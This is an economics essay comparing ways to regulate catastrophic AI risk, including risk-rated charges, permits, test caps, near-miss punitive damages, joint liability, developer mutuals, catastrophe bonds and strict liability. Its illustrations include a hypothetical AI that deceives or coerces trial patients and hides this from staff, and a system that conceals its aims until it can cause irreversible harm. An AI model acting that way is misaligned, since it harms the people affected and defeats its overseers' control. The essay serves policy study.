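When beliefs are private, Guerreiro and colleagues look for the best tax with a single rate per user in each period. At the release stage, the best rate is zero if the regulator thinks the system is worth releasing. Otherwise, the tax takes all the developer's revenue. This produces the right decision, but the tax then works like a permit. In the opening example, it would take the whole $10 billion, which would have the same effect as a $12 billion charge or a refusal.

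The tax falls short at the testing stage, where one rate has to suit developers with different beliefs. The table continues the example, assuming the developer is equally likely to agree with the regulator or be the optimist.

| Policy during the test | Test users if the developer agrees with the regulator | Test users if it is more optimistic | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for expected harm | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | $125 million |
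| Best single rate (about $667 more per test user) | 90,000 | 360,000 | $225 million |
| Limit of 250,000 test users | 250,000 | 250,000 | $250 million |

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator cap the test at the size it prefers, then approve the system or order its withdrawal depending on the results. Developers in the model always want to test on at least as many people as the regulator does, so the cap produces the right test size whatever they believe about the danger.

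In this example, the best tax still achieves 90 percent of what the cap does. If the optimist valued the information at five times the regulator's figure, the share would fall to about 69 percent. The tax does worse partly because it has a single rate. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that works as well as the cap. It charges nothing if the developer chooses the right number of users and takes all the developer's revenue, or more, for any other number, so it is a cap enforced by a fine.

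The recommendation has changed since the first drafts. An early version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that neither testing nor approval was enough alone, and that when tests were cheap, the best practical policy was to combine mandatory testing with liability for harm. The March 2025 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), already favoured testing and approval, but it assumed that the developer always suffers harm as a household does. The May 2026 version also covers a developer that suffers no harm and an irreversible release.

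Some financial regulators already let firms try new products on limited groups of customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority started doing so in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed. AI developers also run such tests voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their model, people often found such voluntary testing implausible. In their model, a developer that suffered none of the harm would never hold back a product that people wanted to buy, so Anthropic presumably expected to bear some of the harm or cared about the harm to others.

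### Does the model fit an irreversible catastrophe?

Testing is valuable in the model because the developer can still withdraw the system. If release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should allow systems whose benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the others. Their formulas also imply, though they do not point it out, that a plain upfront charge would then work just as well. The correction for testing disappears because a test can no longer inform a later decision, and the other correction is negligible. The case against an upfront charge is therefore weakest for irreversible harms, which are the ones the charge is meant to cover.

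This special case has no second period, so the developer has no chance to test before an irreversible release. A more realistic version would put a laboratory test before the release. The developer's beliefs would matter again, but perhaps in the opposite direction. In the model, beta tests bring in revenue and most of the harm falls on other people, so optimists test too much. A laboratory test costs the developer money and takes time, so an optimist who expects to find nothing may skip it. Regulators would then need to set a minimum amount of testing.

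The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test does little harm. That is reasonable for fraud or disinformation, but it would be badly wrong for a system that could escape human control during its first week of use, because a test on 1,000 people might carry most of the risk of a full release.

Ordinary use would also reveal little about rare dangers. Even if 250,000 people used a system without a disaster, the risk could still be high enough to cause 1,200 disasters among 100 million users. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system do harm, could reveal far more with a much smaller test.

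The problem is simpler with only one developer, which collects the whole value of its system. A charge for the full harm then never stops a project that is worth its risks. Competing developers would have to leave some of that value to their customers, so a full charge could stop worthwhile projects. Competition also gives developers a reason to rush their tests. A rule that held back every developer equally would reduce that pressure, at least within one country.

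The main model assumes developers can pay any bill. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues limit each payment to the revenue a developer earns in the same period. Charging for actual damage then fails at both the testing and release stages, even when everyone agrees about the risk. An upfront charge still leads to the right release decision, because the charge exceeds revenue only for systems the regulator would want to stop anyway. But it fails during testing. If each test user pays $500 and causes $1,500 of expected harm, the regulator can collect only the $500, so a test of any size costs the developer nothing.

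This limit is too strict for a company with $131 billion on hand, which could easily cover the other $1,000 per test user. It is more realistic for a startup, or for charges so large that no company could pay them. Approval works in either case because it does not depend on collecting money.

The assumption that most favours approval is that the regulator's beliefs are right. Guerreiro and colleagues measure every outcome by those beliefs, and no developer in their model is more worried than the regulator. The developer's optimism also reflects an honest difference of opinion rather than secret test results. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited, and courts can enforce damages. A regulator that relied only on its own beliefs would ignore what such developers know.

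### Slower adoption, with different rates for different uses

Regulators and developers may also come to agree as they learn more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), everyone starts with the same beliefs about a new technology that may cause a disaster, and becomes less worried with each year without one. Some industries that use the technology cannot stop using it after a disaster, which gives society a reason to wait before adopting it everywhere.

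In the main example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it would then be unable to stop, and the damage would be one to five times their output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

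If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is because damage in the model is proportional to the technology's capability, so faster growth makes it more dangerous. Its future benefits are also so large that a short delay barely changes their total. The result depends on the assumption about damage, because when Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage fixed, adoption should be much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up.

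Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a yearly tax for each industry that corrects this:

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the industry could not stop using it. The damage to society is δ times the technology's quality, Q, and companies bear γ times Q. ρ is the discount rate, and g is the technology's growth rate.

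In the slower-growth example, suppose companies bear damage equal to their output. If the damage to society is twice their output, the tax starts at 36 percent of output. If it is five times their output, the tax starts at 143 percent, which no company would pay. After 20 years without a disaster, the higher tax would fall to about 60 percent.

A single tax rate for all industries usually cannot ensure that the most dangerous uses of AI are adopted last. Companies that expect to bear the least damage themselves adopt first, and a single rate delays them all without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so those companies could be among the first to adopt under any uniform tax. An alternative is to ban the most dangerous uses until a set date and leave the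 others unrestricted. In general, combining a uniform tax with such a ban works better than using either alone.

This suggests charging AI developers a higher rate for uses such as virus research, or temporarily banning those uses. But people in the model learn about the danger over time even if nobody uses the technology. If they could learn only from use, they would learn nothing from 20 years without it. The model also treats a disaster as a loss of output and gives no extra weight to losses that threaten survival.

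### When liability beats restrictions

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, views liability more favourably. In his model, everyone has the same beliefs. Researchers and companies choose between two technologies, either of which may prove harmful, and people learn about the harm only from use. If officials can charge for each technology's expected harm, the charge leads to the best choices, given a technical assumption about how research succeeds.

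Gans then assumes that officials can tax or ban a technology only after evidence shows it is harmful. Under this restriction, liability does at least as well as a tax, and a tax does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research does worst, because people keep using the harmful technology in its existing form.

Suppose technology A is worth $20 to a customer and is certain to do $14 of harm to others. Technology B is worth $10 and has an even chance of doing the same harm. Society gains $6 from A and, on average, $3 from B. If officials tax only A, at $14, the customer would keep $6 from A or $10 from B, and so chooses B. Banning A has the same result. Under liability, the customer must also pay if B does harm. Gans caps that payment at the technology's value, so the customer expects to pay $5 for B and keep $5. A still leaves the customer $6, so the customer chooses A, which is also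 better for society.

An upfront charge of $14 on A and $7 on B would also lead to A. Gans ranks liability first only because he does not let officials charge for a danger before anyone has shown that it exists, as a charge for catastrophe risk would. His ranking is a good argument against waiting for proof before charging.

Liability also works well here because the cap is close to the harm. If B instead had a 0.5 percent chance of doing $1,400 of harm, the customer would expect to pay only 5 cents and would choose B. An upfront charge would still be $7, so the customer would choose A. Gans concludes that the case for banning a technology is stronger if it is known to do very large harm.

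### Prices and limits

Economists often use a rule that Martin Weitzman published in 1974 to choose between charging for a harmful activity and limiting it. The rule applies when companies know their own costs and officials have to guess them. As a company does more of the activity, each extra unit usually earns it less and does more harm. A charge is better if the profit from each extra unit falls faster than the harm from each extra unit rises, and a limit is better if the reverse is true.

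Suppose the extra profit falls in a straight line with steepness c and the extra harm rises in a straight line with steepness b. When officials misjudge the profit, the loss under a charge is (b/c)² times the loss under a limit. That makes the loss nine times as large under a charge if the extra harm rises three times as steeply as the extra profit falls, and a ninth as large if it rises a third as steeply. A mistake about the harm doesn't favour either tool, because officials would use the same estimate to set both. So under this rule, disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe is not a reason to prefer a limit.

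If harm rises sharply past a threshold, that is a reason to prefer a limit on computing power to a charge. Suppose that each unit of computing power up to 100 does $10 million of expected harm, and each unit above 100 does $1 billion, because the system becomes able to design a virus. Officials expect the developer to make about $100 million in profit from the first unit and $1 million less from each unit after that. They set a charge of $10 million per unit, expecting the developer to use 90 units. If every unit turns out to be $20 million more profitable than they expected, the developer uses 110. The last 10 units bring it about $150 million before the charge and do $10 billion of expected harm.

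| Policy | If profits are as officials expect | If profits are higher |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of $10 million per unit | 90 units, the best outcome | 110 units, a loss of about $9.9 billion |
| Limit of 100 units | 100 units, a loss of $50 million | 100 units, the best outcome |
| Both | 90 units, the best outcome | 100 units, the best outcome |

The charge discourages units whose benefit is less than their ordinary harm, and the limit guards against the sudden jump. A charge that rose to $1 billion per unit above 100 would serve both purposes.

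Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for AI, which weakens the case for a limit. If officials thought it was equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, the expected harm from one more unit would rise by about $10 million with each unit in that range. That is still ten times as steep as the fall in profit, so a limit would be better. If they knew only that the threshold was between zero and 10,000 units, the increase would be about $0.1 million per unit, and a charge would be better under the rule.

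The rule may not carry over to every industry. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, found that it applies to schooling fish but might not apply where boats have to search for their catch. In a later paper, Weitzman found that in any given situation, either a fixed price or a fixed limit does better on average than letting companies save unused permits or borrow from future ones. Saved permits would be especially risky for AI, since a developer could use several years' worth in one training run.

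### Combining a charge with a permit

Disagreement about the exact odds of a disaster affects the size of a charge more than it affects the decision to approve a project. If a project is worth $10 billion and could cause a $10 trillion disaster, the regulator should approve it whenever the risk is below one in 1,000. An expert who estimates the risk at one in 10,000 and another who estimates it at one in 100,000 would both approve the project, but the first would set a charge of $1 billion and the second $100 million.

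But to decide whether to approve a project, the regulator also has to know what the project is worth, which it doesn't need to know to set a charge. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator knows exactly how much users value the system, but the developer usually knows more about this. If the regulator in the opening example thought the release was worth $10 billion when it was worth $50 billion, it would refuse to approve it. Under a $12 billion charge, the developer would pay and go ahead.

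The model also leaves out precautions. Its developer can change how many people use the system but cannot make it safer, so in the model nothing is lost when an approved developer pays no tax. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would halve the damage in the opening example. The optimistic developer expects it to save only $1 billion in damages, so it would not buy the precaution under liability. But the precaution would cut a risk-rated charge from $12 billion to $6 billion, so the developer would buy it and go ahead with a profit of $2 billion, whatever it believed about the danger.

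A regulator that knew about the precaution could make it a condition of approval. But developers often discover better safeguards after approval. If a second precaution cost $1 billion and cut the remaining damage from $6 billion to $3 billion, a developer with a permit and no charge would have little reason to buy it. With a risk-rated charge each year, buying the precaution would reduce the developer's charges by more than the precaution cost.

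There is therefore a good case for using a permit or a hard limit to stop the most dangerous projects, and a charge to reduce the risk from those that go ahead. But developers would then have to satisfy two sets of rules. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that dominant companies may shape regulation to suit themselves, which they could do with either tool.

The limit adds the most protection when it is based on different evidence from the charge. If officials used one expert survey for both, a single bad estimate could make the charge too low and the limit too loose. They could instead base the charge on experts' probability estimates and the limit on what independent testers find a system can do.

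## Could other arrangements do the same job?

A charge and a limit both require officials to judge a system before it has hurt anyone. Gabriel Weil would instead wait for a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, then have a court make the developer pay for the risk it took. Other writers would rely on a developer's rivals, an insurer that developers own together, investors in bonds, or ordinary damages under a stricter rule.

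### Damages after a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff. The drug makes 100 of them ill. Each has losses of $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But a system that lies to its operators might have done something much worse. Suppose the jury decides that releasing it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion. The court splits this among the patients as punitive damages, adding $20 million to each one's $100,000, so that the developer pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has the money.

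Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected uninsurable harm at the time of release. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss that courts could make the developer pay for, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries. Every patient in the clinical trial has the same injury, so EP/EA is 1 and S is $2 billion × 0.01, or $20 million.

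If juries applied the formula accurately, a developer that made a catastrophe less likely would save as much as under an accurate risk-rated charge. It would save nothing in punitive damages by preventing some of the smaller injuries without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

This depends on CT being an expected loss, which accounts for the chance that no accident happens. The $2 billion total is correct if an accident like this one was almost certain. If the chance was 10 percent, the award has to be $20 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. Weil suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. That would produce a $2 billion award in both cases, so at a 10 percent chance the developer would expect to pay only $200 million. If the chance was 1 percent, the correct award would be $200 billion, and a developer worth $100 billion could pay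 only half of it.

Weil prefers liability to a tax partly because AI accidents should be easier to trace than climate damage. Patients deceived by an AI system can find out which system it was, whereas nobody can show whose carbon dioxide caused a particular flood. A tax would also require officials to estimate each developer's risk, which liability leaves to the developers. On the AXRP podcast, Weil called this liability a "misalignment tax". He wants it to be larger than the "alignment tax", AI researchers' term for the extra cost of building a system that does what its makers intended.

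### Trout's objections

Trout offered his upfront fee as an alternative to this plan. He objected that the plan is legally novel, that suitable accidents are scarce, that courts' estimates may be poor and that the signal to developers is weak. Weil has answered similar objections, though not in a direct reply to Trout.

No court has used punitive damages in this way. Trout warns that doing so might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process and would require a change affecting all of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Weil largely agrees that it would be difficult. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them greatly exceed ordinary damages. In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times as large as ordinary damages. Weil told AXRP that courts had already ignored a well-known argument by Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky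 that punitive damages should make up for the injuries nobody sues over.

He therefore looks to legislatures, which could change the rules for AI alone and give developers clear notice, which would weaken a due process challenge. But he acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. They would also have to change the law on deaths. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Strictly applied, that rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero.

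Trout also objects that accidents closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to find. Weil replies that a few would be enough, and that developers might become more careful simply because they expected to be sued. But he concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the method would not work for dangers unlikely to produce warning shots (smaller accidents of the same kind). One such danger is a system that can hide its aims until it can do irreversible harm. Weil told AXRP that even such a system might make a failed attempt first, or have goals too narrow for it to mind getting caught, but he did not claim to know how often this would happen.

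Developers could also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe any less likely. If $100 million of extra training stopped a system from ever deceiving anyone over small matters, it could save the developer $2 billion in expected punitive damages. Society would then lose both the payment and the warning. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a danger and says juries should give heavy weight to EP, the link between the injury and the catastrophe. That helps when some accidents still happen, but if none do, there is no lawsuit in which to apply the formula.

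Trout also expects courts' estimates of the risk to be improvised and to vary widely. Weil thinks juries need only be right on average, since developers respond to the payment they expect. This is true only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, but juries award $200 billion one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time. The average award is still $20 billion, but a developer worth $100 billion could pay only half of a $200 billion award, so its expected payment is $10 billion.

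The economist Robin Hanson suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that increases damages with the number of listed danger signs present in an accident. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and some signs are not yes-or-no matters. He would welcome a better formula that a legislature could write into law, but he does not think anyone yet knows enough to write one.

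Weil thinks juries have an important advantage over officials because they can see how a system failed. But he says N should be what a reasonable developer would have estimated before release, so the jury cannot raise the probability simply because an accident happened. The accident can still reveal a danger that the developer knew about or should have noticed. It will also bring out internal documents and test results that an agency might never have seen. But jurors who have just heard from 100 injured patients may find it hard to imagine how safe the system looked beforehand.

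Finally, Trout argues that a possible award in a future lawsuit is a weak and noisy signal, and that developers might spend their money on good lawyers instead of safety. Weil's answer is to require liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. The developer would then have to persuade a cautious insurer to cover it before releasing anything, and would pay for the risk through its premium. That works for an award of $2 billion, but an award of $200 billion would be at least ten times the most that Trout estimates commercial insurance could cover.

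Weil's later paper, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), reflects this limit. He still favours compulsory insurance but expects premiums to leave out extreme risks, because an insurer that could not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to estimate its probability. He now presents near-miss damages as one of several tools for those risks. He also argues that preventing ordinary accidents would prevent some catastrophes. His example is a July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, which he also expects in the worst disasters.

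### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the others should pay the rest. The plan resembles the deferred premium for nuclear reactors, but each company's share would depend on how risky it is. Regulators could estimate that risk with a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI. Friedman compares this with US deposit insurance. But all three inputs measure size, so the formula would have the same flaw as a flat charge unless it also accounted for safety.

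Developers would have a reason to watch one another, since each could lose money through a rival's mistake. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, and suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law. Developers might also respond to a danger faster than officials, who have fewer experts and slower procedures.

A developer might take more risk if its rivals would cover part of the damage. Friedman's simplest remedy is to have the rivals pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. However, bankruptcy might disrupt that company's safety work or let a less careful company buy its assets. The law could instead have the rivals start paying before the company runs out of money, and treat their payments as loans to be repaid by the company.

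Suppose five developers are worth $100 billion each, and one has a project with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in harm. Under joint liability, victims could collect $500 billion, or 5 percent of their losses, instead of $100 billion. The $2 billion precaution from earlier examples, which halves the risk, would save the five developers only $250 million in expected damages between them, so they would not find it worth buying even if they split the cost. The five could cover all the losses from a $500 billion disaster, but doing so would ruin them.

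Joint liability therefore increases the amount of harm developers could pay for, but only up to a limit. Weil similarly expected ordinary joint liability to raise that limit less than tenfold. Friedman notes that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, 32 times the combined assets of the five companies in the example. His plan also depends on a court first finding one developer liable. If courts rarely did so, the other developers would face little risk of having to pay.

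### An insurer that developers own

Developers could pool some of the money before a disaster by forming a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved the city's firefighting equipment. Their *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) proposes a mutual for the leading AI developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are too slow for this work, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement between lawyers instead of an expert investigation.

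Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani have a business interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. The company develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need, and a mutual might buy such services or compete with them. This interest is a reason to look for support from people who would not profit, though it does not make their argument wrong.

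Other industries offer some support for the idea of a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and Friedman points out that many of the largest US law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete for clients. He suggests that an AI mutual could offer basic cover to developers that met minimum standards and more cover to those that exceeded them. Members would pay premiums in advance, which would give them a reason to take precautions before anything went wrong.

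A mutual's staff would estimate the risk, with help from engineers who understand the technology better than most officials do. Weil warns that auditors have a reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. A mutual's inspectors would also work for the companies they inspect, but leniency towards one member could cost the others money. Members might be reluctant to show competitors their most valuable secrets. They could also agree on standards that newcomers would struggle to meet.

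The premiums would still reflect only the claims the mutual could pay. If five developers each put in $10 billion, the mutual would have $50 billion. A one in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster would then add $50 million to its expected claims, although the expected harm is $10 billion. The risk of extinction would add nothing, since there would be no claims. The mutual's safety standards could still reduce these larger dangers, but its premiums would give members no financial reason to make the standards strict enough.

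### Catastrophe bonds

Farquhar and colleagues suggested catastrophe bonds as a way to set money aside before a disaster, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a version for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a specified disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended.

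The return would consist of a base rate plus a surcharge that fell as the developer became safer. Independent assessors would set the surcharge using a "Catastrophic Risk Index" that drew on tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. To attract investors, developers would have to publish information about their risks and accept outside audits.

The contract also has to define what counts as a disaster that triggers payment. If investors lost their money only after a court awarded damages, the payments would go to the right cases, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might be a poor sign of a catastrophe. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. That would avoid disputes about blame, but careful developers would share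 the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year. Because nobody knows the true odds, they would demand several times that in return, so developers would pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered. If five developers each spent about $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers describes this as a starting point and says the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

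Even $5 billion is only 0.05 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. The reward for safety would be small too. If five developers shared $500 million of cover equally, each would have $100 million. Cutting a developer's rate from 14 to 10 percent would then save it $4 million a year, far too little to justify a $2 billion precaution.

Even at a higher price, investors could lose only what they put in. They would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one if both used up the bond, so its price would not reflect how much worse the second would be. They would also have no reason to demand extra payment for the risk of extinction, which would make their money worthless whether or not they had bought the bond. The surcharge could still reflect extinction risk if the assessors included it in the index, but the incentive would then come from their judgement, as it would under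 a risk-rated charge.

The bonds could still give an agency useful evidence about smaller disasters. Investors who accepted a return of 5 percent instead of 12 percent would probably think the specified event less likely. But the price would also reflect their dislike of uncertainty and their fear of losing money on other investments at the same time, because a serious AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign of higher risk than developers had assumed, but investors might refuse to buy them just because they distrust the definition of a disaster.

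### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published a model bill in July 2026 that would rely on ordinary damages. The bill, described in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make a developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from a single event or build up over 12 months. Victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless or that the model was defective.

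The bill would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. If several frontier developers had worked on a model, victims could collect all their damages from any one of them. For five years, a developer that published a model's weights would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes involving modified versions. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies or defend themselves by saying that the model had acted on its own.

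These rules would make it easier to win a lawsuit, which corresponds to raising p in Shavell's comparison of taxes and liability. They would not help victims if the developer ran out of money. The institute warns that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer can absorb, yet it mentions no compulsory insurance, fund or upfront payment in its summary of the bill.

The thresholds also exclude most near misses. In Weil's clinical trial example, 100 people became ill and lost $10 million, which is below every threshold in the bill. The patients could still sue under existing law, but they would probably have to prove carelessness or a defect. A legislature that wanted damages for near misses would need to apply strict liability to smaller accidents that revealed a larger danger.

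Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues against strict liability and for a version of negligence that lets courts weigh a developer's risks against the benefits to other people. Publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, might help some criminals but help defenders more. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the crimes and get no credit for helping the defenders. Weil would reward such benefits with grants or tax credits instead, because excusing developers from paying for harm also helps those whose systems bring no wider benefit. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability probably gives companies close to bankruptcy less reason to be careful than negligence does, as Shavell also found in his 1986 model.

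Ramakrishnan has a wider objection that also applies to near-miss damages. A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that victims could later use against it, so it may prefer not to look, even though society depends on developers to find new risks. He concludes that governments or independent experts need the power to check developers' safety work beforehand. An upfront charge could also discourage developers from looking for dangers, unless an agency required safety tests or charged more to developers that had not done them.

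### Who would estimate the risk?

| Arrangement | When developers pay | Who estimates the risk | Harm above the available money | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | After a smaller accident | Juries, with expert witnesses | Included in the award, up to what the developer can pay | Priced, if a near miss comes first |
| Joint industry liability | After a disaster | Developers and their rivals; regulators set the shares | Falls on victims or the public | Not priced |
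| Developers' mutual | Before, through premiums | The mutual's staff and members | Falls on victims or the public | Not priced |
| Catastrophe bonds | Before, through yearly payments | Investors and safety assessors | Falls on victims or the public | Only if the safety index counts it |
| Strict liability bill | After a disaster | Each developer, privately | Falls on victims or the public | Not priced |

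Only the strict liability bill leaves it entirely to developers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which they have to do when they decide how careful to be. The court measures the damage after it happens. Under joint liability, the court doesn't have to estimate a probability either, but regulators have to judge which companies are riskier, and companies have to decide which rivals to worry about.

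The other three arrangements would give the task of pricing the harm to investors, a mutual's members or juries. Investors and members, like insurers, would have money at stake only up to what they could pay, so they would be no better than an agency at pricing harm above that amount. Juries would have to estimate the full uninsurable harm, just as an agency would, and they would know more about the system only if an accident had already happened.

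Near-miss damages are therefore the only real substitute for an upfront charge, and only for dangers that come with a warning. Joint liability and a mutual would work better alongside a charge, because they increase how much of the harm developers can pay for. In the example with five developers, joint liability would add $400 billion to what victims could collect. The charge for a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster could then fall from $9.9 billion to $9.5 billion.

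A government could also use near-miss damages to correct a charge that turned out to be too low. Suppose an agency had put the risk from the clinical trial system at 0.02 percent and charged its developer $200 million. If a jury later put the risk at 0.2 percent, the court could subtract the charge from the $2 billion in damages and award the remaining $1.8 billion. A developer that expected this would have less to gain from persuading the agency to accept a low estimate.

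## Where would the money go, and what have lawmakers proposed?

An upfront charge can make developers safer even if the government never spends the money. In an earlier example, a $2 billion precaution cuts a developer's charge from $10 billion to $5 billion. The developer has the same reason to take the precaution whether the government keeps the $5 billion it still collects for victims or uses it to repay debt. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, points out in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that the ideal regulatory tax raises nothing, because it ends the behaviour it targets. A charge for catastrophe risk would still raise money as long as developers took some risk.

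The charge gives developers less incentive to make their systems safer if the money is spent in ways that benefit them. Suppose five developers pay $1 billion each, and the government spends the $5 billion on research that saves each of them $1 billion. If one developer makes its system safer and pays $500 million less, the research budget shrinks by a tenth, and the developer loses $100 million of the savings from research. Its net reward for safety is therefore $400 million instead of $500 million.

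### Victims, preparation and oversight

The most obvious use of the money is to compensate victims, but a fund could hold far too little when a disaster happens. If developers did ten training runs a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the charges would come to $10 billion a year. A disaster would happen about once every 1,000 years on average, which is long enough for the fund to collect the full $10 trillion. But if one happened after ten years, the fund would hold only $100 billion, or 1 percent of the losses. The government would have to borrow the rest or leave most victims unpaid.

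A fund that size could still cover a $100 billion disaster in full. It could also pay victims quickly, without making them prove who was at fault, and recover the money from the developer later. The funds for oil spills and bank failures work similarly, and they also have trouble covering the largest losses.

No fund can compensate anyone for extinction, so money collected for that risk is useful only if the government spends it beforehand. The same is partly true of disasters that people survive, because money cannot buy vaccines or hospital beds that do not exist. If $3 billion of stockpiled vaccines cut the harm in the example from $10 trillion to $9 trillion, the expected harm would fall by $1 billion a year, which would equal the cost of the vaccines after three years. Developers' charges would also fall by a tenth.

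Faivre and Cen suggest spending tax revenue on oversight of AI. Governments struggle to compete with companies for technical staff, and many rules depend on audits and tests that nobody has paid to develop. But an agency funded by the charge would lose income whenever developers became safer, which would give it a reason to keep its risk estimates high. It might also hesitate to stop a dangerous project whose developer was about to pay $10 billion. A legislature could avoid both problems by setting the agency's budget independently of the charge.

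The best amount to spend on research, vaccines or inspectors has little to do with how much the charge raises. If researchers could make good use of only $5 billion and the charge brought in $80 billion, a law reserving all of it for research would waste most of the money. The other $75 billion could instead pay for ordinary public services or replace other taxes.

### Matching developers' research money

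Trout would use part of the revenue to help developers pay for safety research. One developer's discovery can make every developer's models safer, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. He recommends a matching scheme called quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl described in 2019. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would give money to the ones they liked, and the government would add to each project according to a formula. If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

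F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Suppose four developers each give $1 million. The square root of a million is 1,000, the four roots add up to 4,000, and the square of that is 16 million. The project therefore gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing. For the same total, the match is larger when more developers contribute, on the assumption that broad support is a sign that the research benefits many of them.

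Suppose each dollar of research saves each of the four developers 40 cents. The research is worth doing because each dollar saves them $1.60 in total, but no developer would pay a dollar to save 40 cents. Under quadratic funding, when all four give the same amount, an extra dollar from one of them adds about $4 to the project. That saves the contributor about $1.60, so it has a reason to give.

Under the formula, an extra dollar from developer i adds (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars to the project. Each developer therefore keeps giving until its own benefit from one more dollar of research falls to √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ). These fractions add up to one across all developers, so giving stops when another dollar of research would bring the developers a combined benefit of one dollar.

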